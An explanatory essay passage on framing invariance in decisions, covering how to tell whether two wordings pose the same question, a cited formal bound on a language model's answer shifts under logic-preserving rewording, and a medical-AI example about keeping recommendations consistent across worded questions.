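Two descriptions of a choice pose the same question if each follows from the other and neither suggests a fact that the other leaves out. To check this, one can list, for each description, what each option would do, to whom, with what probability and through whose action. If the lists differ, the right answer may differ too. If they match but the wording of one description suggests another fact, such as an unusually high death rate, one should find out whether it is true, add the answer to both descriptions and ask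 the question again. Anyone who still wants to give two answers should have to name a factual difference that justifies them.

People with different moral theories will disagree about which differences justify a new answer. A utilitarian will ignore whether a death results from an act or an omission unless it affects someone's welfare, while a critic of utilitarianism may think the distinction matters in itself. They can debate that ethical question openly, and neither view requires the word "saved" to change the answer.

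For a language model, Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a mathematical version of invariance. Let x be a question, t(x) a rewording that preserves its logic, and P the probabilities that the model gives to possible continuations. The requirement is

V(P given x, P given t(x)) ≤ ε

where V is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of continuations, and ε is a small tolerance. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", and says "yes" 80% of the time to one version and 70% to the other, V is 0.1. The formula doesn't identify which rewordings preserve the logic, so somebody has to compare the lists of facts first. For questions that swap "approve" and "oppose", the comparison must also be between the decisions and not the words, because a consistent model should change its "yes" to "no".

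Two patients with the same condition and the same wishes might ask a medical AI "Should I have the operation?" and "Should I really risk the operation?" The word "risk" is evidence that the second patient is worried, so the system should discuss the dangers more fully with them. But it should give both patients the same recommendation, because the wording doesn't make the operation any more likely to be dangerous. If developers find that swapping the questions changes the recommendation, the system should tell both patients that the choice is close or that it can't give reliable advice.
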